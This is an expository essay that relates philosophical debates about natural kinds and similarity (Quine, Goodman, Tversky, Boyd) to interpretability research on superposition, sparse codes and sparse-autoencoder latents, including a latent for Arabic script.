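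The definition of a kind by paradigm and foil fails for ordinary objects. If the paradigm is a red rubber ball, a yellow rubber ball is more similar to it overall than a fire engine is. Any foil that lets in the fire engine therefore also lets in the yellow ball, so no foil picks out exactly the red things. The definition can pick out colours if objects are compared by colour rather than overall.

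Under Quine's other definition, which he adapted from Carnap, a set is a kind if, for every thing outside it, some member differs more from that thing than from any other member.

Quine tested this on the set of things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Every member has at least two of the three properties, so any two members share at least one. A yellow rubber ball is outside the set because it has only one of the properties, roundness. It shares that with a red rubber ball and a yellow wooden croquet ball, but it shares none of the three with a red wooden block. The set counts as a kind if nothing outside it resembles every member at least as much as the two least similar members resemble each other. The set is another example of an imperfect community, with colour, shape and material in place of tones.

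Quine concluded that nobody knew how to define kinds by similarity. *Natural kinds* (2016), a lecture handout on his essay, likewise describes the notions of kind and similarity as fundamental but hard to define formally.

The problem with the set is that learning something new about some of its members, such as that they float, gives no reason to expect it of the rest. This is true even though "at least two of red, round and wooden" is a clear condition that anyone could use to sort objects.

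### Green and grue

Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can reasonably extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. He invented "grue" to show that not every predicate is projectible. Burke's *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction* uses a version with a cut-off date of 1 January 2000. A thing is grue if someone examined it before that date and found it green, or if nobody had examined it by then and it is blue.

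An object is grue if it is green and was first examined before 2000, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before 2000 was green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the first claim implies that an emerald first examined in 2001 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

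Nobody expects a blue emerald, but it's hard to say why. The date in the definition of "grue" looks suspicious, but Goodman replied that "green" also needs a date if it is defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen". "Bleen" applies to things examined before 2000 and found blue, and to other things if they are green. People who grew up with these two words would have to explain our word "green" as "grue if examined before 2000, and otherwise bleen".

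Burke points out that real science has had similar problems. People once classed whales as fish based on a limited range of visible features, and the classification worked well within that range. Burke's solution, taken from John Dewey, is that a definition that builds in a limit on observation keeps us from using the methods that would test it. That seems right about grue, but it doesn't help much when nobody has noticed the limit.

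Names for latents carry this risk because researchers and language models base them on the texts they happened to read. For example, Peng and colleagues found a latent for both mathematical transforms and Autobots. Someone who had read only the mathematical texts would have named it after the mathematics, and the name would have fitted every text they had read.

Quine proposed that a predicate is projectible when it picks out a kind, and he applied this to a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, but it doesn't seem to be evidence about the color of ravens. Quine's explanation was that ravens form a kind but non-ravens don't, so the leaf supports neither statement. It follows that the things outside a kind need not form a kind themselves.

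*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) objects that this explains very little. The concept of a quark is central to our best theories, but it is very hard to say what makes it more natural than many grue-like concepts. If we can recognise natural kinds only by finding out which predicates project well, we can't use those kinds to decide which predicates we *should* project.

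### From animal similarity to theory

Quine thought a sense of similarity has to come before any learning. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine* turn this into a rough definition. One stimulus is more similar to a second than to a third if it evokes a response the animal learned for stimuli like the second, rather than one learned for stimuli like the third. This definition compares three stimuli at a time and needs no list of properties.

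Natural selection could explain why these innate comparisons work, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die early. The computer scientist John McCarthy suspected that Quine had assumed too little innate structure. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), he observed that children learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", which suggests that the division of a scene into objects is innate, or at least earlier than language, and that some kinds may be innate too. He also thought that AI researchers should avoid the raven puzzle by giving a robot a restricted language that couldn't express the statement about non-black things.

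Our innate sense of similarity is only a starting point for identifying natural kinds. By ordinary standards a marsupial mouse is much more like a house mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of its ancestry. Quine wrote, in an essay excerpted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that scientific similarity depends on how far two things could replace each other as parts of "the cosmic machine".

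Once a science is advanced enough, it no longer needs a general notion of similarity. A chemist can compare two substances by which atoms their molecules contain and how those atoms are connected, and the word "similar" then adds nothing. Quine regarded this as a mark of a mature science.

By analogy, two activations in a neural network would be alike in Quine's scientific sense if the later layers did the same thing with both, even if the two were far apart in activation space. To find this out, we need to know what the later layers compute, which we can't determine from the distances between activations alone.

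### Goodman's arithmetic

Goodman was more critical of similarity than Quine was. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) calls it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". The seventh stricture, the most general, is based on counting the properties that things share.

If we measure the similarity of two things by how many properties they share, and count membership in any class as a property, then any two things are equally similar. For example, a red rubber ball, a red wooden block, a yellow croquet ball and a yellow rubber ball form 15 non-empty classes. The red ball and the red block are both in four of these: the class of just those two, the two classes that add one of the other objects, and the class of all four. Every other pair also shares four classes, including the red block and the yellow rubber ball, which differ in colour, shape and material. In general, any two of n objects share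 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes.

Goodman argued that counting only the important properties doesn't settle which things are similar, because importance changes with context. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care where it is going and who owns it. They will disagree about which bags are most alike, and none of them is mistaken.

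*First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) gives two more examples from the literature on concepts. A zebra is more similar to a barber pole than to a horse if similarity depends heavily enough on stripes. Plums and lawnmowers have infinitely many properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on.

Goodman agreed that people who call two things similar must say in what respect, but he thought that saying so made the notion of similarity redundant. To say that two discs are similar in both being red is just to say that both are red.

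Goodman made one partial exception, for orderings of qualities such as hues and pitches. If several laboratory methods for comparing colours produce closely matching maps, distance on the map is a reasonable standard of similarity between colours. But he thought such results create a measure of similarity rather than reveal an existing one. He also denied that reliable measures for each quality would add up to a constant measure of overall similarity between objects.

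### Tversky's formula

Psychologists went on using similarity, and in 1977 Amos Tversky gave them a formula that allows for much of what Goodman had complained about. Let A be the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b. ("Features" here are just properties on the experimenter's list.) Then

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A ∖ B) − β f(B ∖ A)

The function f measures how salient a set of features is. The formula takes the salience of the features that a and b share, then subtracts the salience of those only a has and of those only b has. The non-negative coefficients θ, α and β weight the three terms.

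Suppose that red has salience 3 and round has salience 2, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and that we consider only these two features. The yellow rubber ball and the red one are both round, and only the red ball is red, so the similarity of the yellow ball to the red one is 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The similarity of the red ball to the yellow one is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, because redness now belongs to the first object and is weighted by α.

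This asymmetry is deliberate. Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A distance can't represent that judgement, because the distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a.

Context affects similarity judgements by changing which features people consider and how salient those features are. Tversky found that people tend to ignore a feature shared by every object in a comparison. Being European makes no difference when every country on a list is European, but it does once a country from elsewhere is added, which can change how similar the original countries seem to one another.

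The philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven used this work in 2011 to argue that Goodman had overstated his case against similarity. In their view, similarity depends on context but is still clear, because we can state exactly what changes with the context and keep a separate scale for each. They also questioned the arithmetic, which assumes that a property is just a class and that every class is a property. A defender of similarity can reject either assumption.

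They are right that similarity is respectable enough for psychology. It doesn't follow that similarities can fix which kinds there are, and Decock and Douven acknowledge that Tversky's model makes no attempt at this. It takes the list of features as given. (They put more hope in accounts that treat properties as regions of a space.)

### Working backwards with additive clustering

In 1979 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie published a method for going from similarities back to properties. Additive clustering keeps only the part of Tversky's formula that concerns shared features:

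s_ij = Σ_k w_k p_ik p_jk

Here p_ik is 1 if object i belongs to class k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of class k, which can't be negative. The product p_ik p_jk is 1 only when both objects belong to the class, so the similarity of two objects is the total weight of the classes they share. An object can belong to any number of classes. The researcher starts with the similarities, usually taken from people's judgements, and uses a computer to search for the classes and weights that best reproduce them.

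Suppose only three properties of the four objects matter, with weights of 3 for red, 2 for round and 1 for wooden.

| Object | Red (3) | Round (2) | Wooden (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rubber ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red wooden block | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow croquet ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow rubber ball | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives six similarities:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Red rubber ball, red wooden block | 3 |
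| Red rubber ball, yellow croquet ball | 2 |
| Red rubber ball, yellow rubber ball | 2 |
| Yellow croquet ball, yellow rubber ball | 2 |
| Red wooden block, yellow croquet ball | 1 |
| Red wooden block, yellow rubber ball | 0 |

If we start from these six numbers alone, without the properties, no class can contain both the block and the yellow rubber ball, because their similarity is 0. That leaves only two possible classes with three members. One contains the three balls, which are the round things. The other contains the red ball, the block and the croquet ball, which is Quine's imperfect community.

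The imperfect community can have a weight of at most 1, because the block and the croquet ball have a similarity of only 1. Any solution that includes it needs at least five classes to make up the remaining similarities. The red, round and wooden classes account for all the similarities, and no other set of three or fewer classes does, so preferring fewer classes gives the right answer. Given only which pairs have some similarity, Carnap's method would wrongly find the two classes of three and never separate the red things from the wooden ones.

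Degrees of similarity can also reveal a companion. If each shared tone adds 1, then Carnap's chords c-e-g and c-e have a similarity of 2, while c-e-g and the single tone c have a similarity of 1. All three belong to the class of sounds with c, so that class can't account for the difference, which comes from the missing tone e.

But this success depends on the weights. If red, round and wooden each have weight 1, every pair has similarity 1 except the block and the yellow rubber ball, which still have 0. The three correct classes fit these similarities, but so do three others, each with weight 1: the imperfect community, the red ball with the yellow rubber ball, and the croquet ball with the yellow rubber ball. Both sets have three classes, so neither the similarities nor the preference for few classes favors the correct one.

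Additive clustering can give persuasive results on real data. Applied to people's judgments of how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are, it finds classes such as 2, 4 and 8, or 3, 6 and 9, alongside runs of neighbouring numbers. A number such as 8 can belong with both the powers of two and the large numbers, which a method that sorts everything into separate groups couldn't represent.

But additive clustering can't show that the classes are discrete, because it always describes similarity in terms of discrete classes. For example, four planks might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres long, with the similarity of any two defined as 3 minus the difference between their lengths. Four classes, each with weight 1, reproduce all six similarities exactly: the three shortest planks, the three longest, the two shortest and the two longest. Each class has a sharp boundary and would be easy to name, but nothing about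 the planks marks those boundaries.

### The same sum inside a network

The activations of a neural network lead to nearly the same formula. A common measure of how similar two activations are is their inner product, which we get by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the linear representation hypothesis holds, with feature i at strength zᵢ(x) along a direction aᵢ of length 1. Then the inner product for inputs x and y is

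f(x) · f(y) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) zᵢ(y) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ(x) zⱼ(y) (aᵢ · aⱼ)

The first sum covers features that both inputs have. If each feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength, this sum is the additive clustering formula, and the weight of a feature is the square of its strength. The second sum is interference, which is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other.

In the example with four objects, the strengths would be √3 for red, √2 for round and 1 for wooden. If the feature directions are at right angles, the inner products between objects are exactly the six similarities in the table. If each pair of directions instead has an inner product of 0.1, the block and the yellow rubber ball get a similarity of about 0.39, although they share none of these features.

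Interference stays manageable in larger spaces when few features are active, but it isn't negligible. With 3,072 dimensions, random feature directions, and 128 features of strength 1 active in each of two texts, the second sum is typically about 2 in size, positive or negative. Twenty shared features would stand out clearly against that, but a single one would not.

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations themselves, but its best achievable loss, and the latent values that reach it, depend only on how similar the activations are pair by pair. If we rotate all the activations, and rotate the encoder and decoder to match, the loss stays the same. A full table of inner products, including that of each activation with itself, determines the activations up to a rotation or reflection. Access to the activations therefore gives the autoencoder less of an advantage over additive clustering,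 which works from pairwise similarities, than it seems to. Carnap's problem therefore arises here too, with degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no relation, and a penalty on activity instead of a preference for few classes.

Latents can take any value from zero upwards, whereas p_ik has to be 0 or 1. Researchers can therefore look for sharp membership in a latent's values, which they could not do with the classes from additive clustering.

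### Essences, clusters and conventions

Whether a natural kind needs sharp boundaries depends on what a natural kind is. On the oldest view, each kind has an essence, a condition that all its members meet and nothing else does. The standard example is gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. An atom with 78 is platinum, and no element lies in between. This view rules out graded membership, so a quantity that varies continuously could not by itself define a kind.

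Many essentialists also hold that kinds form a hierarchy, so two kinds can overlap only if one includes the other, as metals include gold. By that rule, reports about tennis and news from England couldn't both be kinds, since some texts are both and neither class includes the other. But the rule looks doubtful even in the sciences. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are made of RNA, and many proteins are not enzymes. It would be odd to reject either category for that reason.

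Biological species fit the idea of essences badly. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) explains that no genetic, anatomical or ecological trait belongs to all members of a species and only to them. In a ring species, neighbouring populations interbreed all the way around an obstacle such as a mountain range, but the populations at the two ends don't interbreed where they meet. Like sharing a tone, interbreeding is not transitive, so it doesn't divide the animals into separate groups.

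Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits such cases. He describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and a shared environment. A member needs enough of the properties, but no single one is necessary, so we should expect borderline cases such as hybrids. Boyd (1991) argues in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that causes in the world, not our choices, still determine what belongs to the kind.

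Quine's class of things that are at least two of red, round and wooden has the form of a cluster, because no property is necessary and any two are sufficient. But no cause makes red things tend to be round, or round things tend to be wooden, so finding two of the properties is no evidence for the third. In a species, finding some of the traits is good evidence for the others. The two classes have the same logical form, and an account based on similarity alone has trouble separating them.

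Boyd's account probably doesn't cover every kind. P. D. Magnus points out that electrons are a natural kind although no mechanism holds a cluster of their properties together. One can accept that kinds in biology are clusters of properties and that kinds in physics are defined by something closer to essences.

On Boyd's view, a latent can overlap with others and take graded values and still correspond to a natural kind, but something must cause the similarities among the inputs it responds to. That cause could be in the world or in the network. The letters, vocabulary and grammar of Arabic occur together because people write in Arabic, and they would do so even if no network had ever read any. A network might also have its own mechanism that treats a group of inputs alike. Changing a latent and watching the output tests for the network's mechanism but provides no evidence about a cause in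 the world.

Conventionalists think that people draw the boundaries between kinds to suit their purposes. Goodman refused to call kinds "natural" at all, according to *What are the true clusters?* (2015), which applies this debate to statistical methods that sort data into groups. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, accepted that some classifications are more natural than others but denied that there is such a thing as a natural kind. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) considers an intermediate position, that the difference between natural and other classifications is one of degree, with classes such as "yellow things" depending partly on human senses.

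On a conventionalist view, overlap and graded membership raise no problem, because we can have as many classifications as we have uses for and put the cut-offs where they are convenient. A small dictionary and a large one could then both be correct, as a road map and a geological map of the same county are. Some classes can still be better than others. *What are the true clusters?* stresses that some categorisations seem impossible to escape, and a conventionalist can object to a latent that combines mathematical transforms with Autobots, since it is hard to think of a purpose the combination would serve.

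## Five features in two dimensions: overlap with known categories underneath

It's hard to prove that a latent is a mistake without a list of the language model's true features, even when the latent combines mathematical transforms with Autobots. This problem doesn't arise in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, because the researchers chose the features themselves. Others had already suggested that networks use superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

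### The model

Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the smaller space. To rebuild feature i, the network measures h along Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Written out, this is

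x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. Interference from feature j is zero if j is inactive or if the two features' directions are at right angles.

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with the error on each feature multiplied by an importance Iᵢ to reflect that some features matter more than others for a task. For example, detecting floppy ears is very useful for telling dog breeds apart.

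### Dropped, separate or superposed

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are active.

| Share of inputs on which a given feature is zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| None | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon |

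This extra storage requires the ReLU. A purely linear network does best by keeping as many features as it has dimensions and dropping the rest.

To see why the ReLU matters, suppose that all features are equally important and that only one is active at a time, at strength 1. The loss is then

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from storing features badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the other three gives a loss of 3. A pentagon of unit-length directions with no bias gives a loss of 0.95, because the ReLU removes negative interference. Without the ReLU, the same pentagon gives a loss of 7.5, and shortening its directions reduces this to 3 at best, which is no better than dropping three features.

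Elhage and colleagues also studied two features in one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). The sign of h then shows which feature is active. If both are active, they partly cancel, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 give h = 0.5. The network then outputs 0.5 for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one.

We can calculate when superposition gives a lower loss than dropping a feature. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the features have importance 1 and I, where I ≤ 1. Dropping the less important feature gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), assuming the network always outputs that feature's average value. Storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, since errors occur only when both are active. With equal importance, superposition is better if p is below 4/7,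 or about 57%. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, p has to be below 16%.

At the threshold, the best arrangement jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found this sharp change both in their calculations and in trained networks. They also found one when they made a single feature of a pentagon rarer. The other four features moved towards it until it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were. The best solution then changed to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped. So a real feature of the data can be missing from the network just because it is rare.

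### The shapes

In larger networks, the features form small groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how much the features, including i itself, share that direction. The values of Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions:

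- 3/4, for four features in three dimensions (a tetrahedron)
- 2/3, for three features in two dimensions (a triangle)
- 1/2, for two features in one dimension (an opposite pair)
- 2/5, for five features in two dimensions (a pentagon)
- 3/8, for eight features in three dimensions (a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees)

Directions in different groups are at right angles, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this structure looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part peculiar to their model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

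### Reading a pentagon

Suppose five features have unit-length directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle and numbered in order. The inner product is cos 72° = 0.309 for two neighbouring directions and cos 144° = −0.809 for two that aren't neighbours. The table shows the measurement along each direction, before the bias and the ReLU, when the active features have strength 1.

| Active | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output with a bias of −0.309 |
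|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | Feature 1 at 0.691 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | Features 1 and 2 at 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Feature 2 at 0.309 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative measurements and the bias removes the small positive ones on features 2 and 5. The bias also reduces the output for feature 1, but longer directions can make up for this. If every direction has length 1.203 and the bias is −0.447, the output for feature 1 is 1. Trained networks similarly have a slight negative bias and directions longer than 1.

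The network is also right when two neighbouring features are active. But if features 1 and 3 are active, their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. Five of the ten possible pairs are not neighbours, and the network makes the same kind of error on each of them.

Features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, together produce exactly the same two numbers as feature 2 at strength 0.618, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation alone. A preference for simple explanations makes things worse because it favors feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 are active. Carnap's rules failed in the same way on the chords c-d, d-f and c-f, where the most economical analysis gave all three a common property that didn't exist.

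### When a sparse code is unique

A sparse code is a list of feature strengths in which most entries are zero. Under a condition from signal processing, only one such code fits an activation. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) defines the spark of a dictionary as the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, where m is now the maximum number of active features in a code, no two codes give the same activation.

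To prove this, suppose two different codes, each with at most m active features, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m feature directions that equals zero. Those directions would be linearly dependent, which is impossible if the smallest dependent set has more than 2m directions.

Any two directions of the pentagon are independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent, so its spark is 3. Codes with one active feature are therefore unique (3 > 2 × 1), but uniqueness is not guaranteed with two (3 < 2 × 2). The misreading of features 1 and 3 comes from the dependence W₁ − 0.618 W₂ + W₃ = 0. The report from Wimbledon had the same problem, with three feature directions in a plane and two active features.

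In d dimensions the spark can be at most d + 1, and randomly chosen directions reach this maximum with probability 1. With 3,072 dimensions and the maximum spark, codes with up to 1,536 active features would be unique, however many features there were in total. This is 12 times the 128 active latents that Peng and colleagues allowed. But real activations contain noise, so they also ruled out sets of directions that are *nearly* dependent.

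*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) uses the spark condition for sparse autoencoders and notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for large dictionaries. An easier check to compute uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign. Codes are unique if they have fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features. For the pentagon, μ is 0.809 and the limit is 1.12, so this check also allows only one active feature. In a larger space where μ is 0.1, the check guarantees uniqueness for at most five active features, even though the true limit may be in the hundreds.

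A code can be unique and still be hard to read. With the bias of −0.447, the network outputs nothing for a lone feature weaker than 0.309, although its activation fits no other single feature. Klindt and colleagues describe a similar gap for sparse autoencoders. In theory, on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions are enough to recover K active features out of N if the directions are known. But a standard sparse autoencoder can't achieve the best possible recovery, because its encoder is just one linear step and one simple nonlinearity. Learning the directions is a separate difficulty, although *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that some of them may be recoverable even when the dictionary fails the spark condition.

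Overlapping directions are therefore compatible with discrete features if few features are active together. Every pair of directions in the pentagon overlaps, yet each feature is either present or absent, and the network can usually recover whether it is present. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and about 2% contain more than one.

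The features are discrete only in a fairly weak sense, though. Each is exactly zero on most inputs, which separates absence from presence, but a present feature can be as weak as 0.001, so there is no gap in value between members and non-members. The network's own boundary is above zero because, with its bias, the network treats weak features as absent.

### Features that exist by construction

The features in these experiments are real because Elhage and colleagues built them into the data. They assumed that features are sparse, that there are more of them than dimensions and that some matter more than others. In the basic model, the features are also independent of each other. The results show what a network does with such features, but not that images or texts are made of them. A sparse autoencoder could decompose a language model's activations into neat sparse components even if the model's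 own computation were organised differently.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, and Elhage and colleagues tested some alternatives. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, while those that always did tended to get directions at right angles, or neighbouring ones if there wasn't enough room.

When there was even less room, two features that always occurred together merged, and the network stored only their sum, along (a + b)/√2. One experiment used two dimensions and three pairs of such features, with strengths that varied independently within each pair. All six features stayed separate when they were active on less than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged at roughly 5 to 15%, and all three had merged by about 25%.

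This is close to Carnap's problem of companionship. The tone e was undetectable because it never occurred without c, and here two features share a direction because neither occurs without the other. But Carnap's list of similarities contained no trace of e, whereas the toy network's inputs distinguish the two features. The network discards the distinction because keeping it would add more error than it removes. The merged direction is therefore one category for the network, even though the data contain more than one.

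### Interference that angles don't explain

The misreading in the pentagon involves features 1 and 3, whose inner product is strongly negative. When only one of them is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference, but when both are active, they nearly cancel. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) measures interference by the angle between two directions and treats overlap as more harmful the more positive the inner product is. That makes sense when one feature is active, but it does not account for this cancellation.

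Whether the five features are ever active together depends on the data. If they were five languages and every text were in just one of them, the active feature could always be identified, even though the angles of the pentagon would be the same.

Positive overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on text from Wikipedia articles. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, appeared in each passage. The features are still known, since each one is the presence of a word, but they are no longer independent. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gives them overlapping directions. When both are present, the interference from "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

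The word "Beatles" is a more extreme case, because the network barely reconstructs it when it is the only input. In real passages, the reconstruction accounts for more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" is present, because the surrounding words contribute. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. A negative bias helps to prevent false alarms when similar words appear without "Beatles".

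Prieto and colleagues present this as a correction to the standard picture, in which interference is noise. The correction is fair for the basic model, although Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features end up side by side. The new result is how much a network can gain from this on real text. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, which is common for language models.

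This makes it harder to read features as categories. Whether a passage contains the word "Beatles" is a yes-or-no question, but the value the network computes for it depends heavily on other words. A high value could mean that the word is there, or that the passage is about 1960s pop music and the bias wasn't strong enough. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference, which arises because unrelated features have to share space, from structural interference, which arises because the features are related. Treating structurally related features as independent directions loses information about how they are related.

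Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes the data into account. The effective interference between latents i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the inner product of their directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. For the five languages πᵢⱼ would be zero, and so would the effective interference, whatever the angles.

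They tested this on sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active at a time. In versions whose encoder and decoder had to use the same directions, the overlap between directions grew during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had mainly separated the latents that were active together. Someone looking only at the angles would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

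When the encoder could have its own directions, much more interference remained. Positive and negative interactions together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed activations. Most of this interference was positive, meaning that latents that were active together tended to point in similar directions.

However, these figures describe latents, not features known to exist. Costa and Tolooshams point out that their measure changes if one latent splits into several, and that a positive value doesn't show that the latents are meaningful or that the network uses them. Two latents could overlap and be active together because they represent related things, like "December" and "Christmas", or because the autoencoder has split one thing into two latents.

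## Arabic script and parts of speech: matching latents to categories people already have

Nobody has a list of the features that a large language model uses, but researchers can compare its latents with categories people already have, such as writing systems and parts of speech. If a latent matches one of these categories closely, it probably reflects something real. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the network may have useful categories that differ from ours, as the Othello network did with "my stone" and "your stone".

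### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of this kind in 2023. They used a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations over 8 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

One of these latents fires on text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. A computer can check this category easily, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic letters in ranges of their own. The researchers scored each string of text s by

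log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so a string made up entirely of Arabic letters is roughly 770 times as likely in Arabic script as in the whole training text.

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the normal rate, so a weak response is evidence of Arabic script, although three out of four such tokens are something else.

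The latent also misses some Arabic. In one sample it didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but a different Arabic latent fired on all five. When an Arabic letter takes up two tokens, this latent usually fires only on the second token, and a third latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's value had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score when negative scores were set to zero.

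No single neuron picks out Arabic script nearly as well as the latent does. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. When the researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found only one example of Arabic script. The latent's direction combines many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. Languages can share neurons with little interference because a text is usually in only one language.

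Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When the prompt was the numbers 1 to 10, holding the latent at its highest observed value changed the model's continuation in line with the label. The autoencoder's training didn't use the model's output, so these results are independent evidence that the network uses the direction.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking latents that were easy to analyse. Arabic script is especially easy because a token either occurs mainly in Arabic script or hardly ever does. They contrasted it with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The token "fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also an abbreviation for French, so the boundary between base64 tokens and ordinary ones is gradual.

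The rule for membership can also be wrong. A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with a rule that matched strings of A, C, G and T. Most of the disagreements the researchers inspected were DNA that the rule had missed, for example because of a space between groups of letters. For a base64 latent, the correlation was only 0.38, probably because the rule also accepted hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent.

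### Choosing a cut-off

To treat a latent as a category, we have to decide how strongly it must fire for a token to count as a member. Suppose 1,300 of a million tokens are in Arabic script, which matches the real proportion. The other counts in the table are invented, but they reproduce the reported 25%, 81% and 98% if "barely active" means a value of at most 1.

| Count a token as Arabic if the value is | Tokens selected | Arabic tokens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
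|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 1,200 | 972 | 81% | 75% | 0.78 |
| above 1 | 1,000 | 922 | 92% | 71% | 0.80 |
| above 5 | 700 | 686 | 98% | 53% | 0.69 |

Raising the cut-off improves precision here and lowers recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is highest at a cut-off of 1, but 5 is better for collecting clean examples of Arabic and 0 is better for missing as little as possible. No cut-off on this latent can recover the 328 Arabic tokens whose value is exactly zero.

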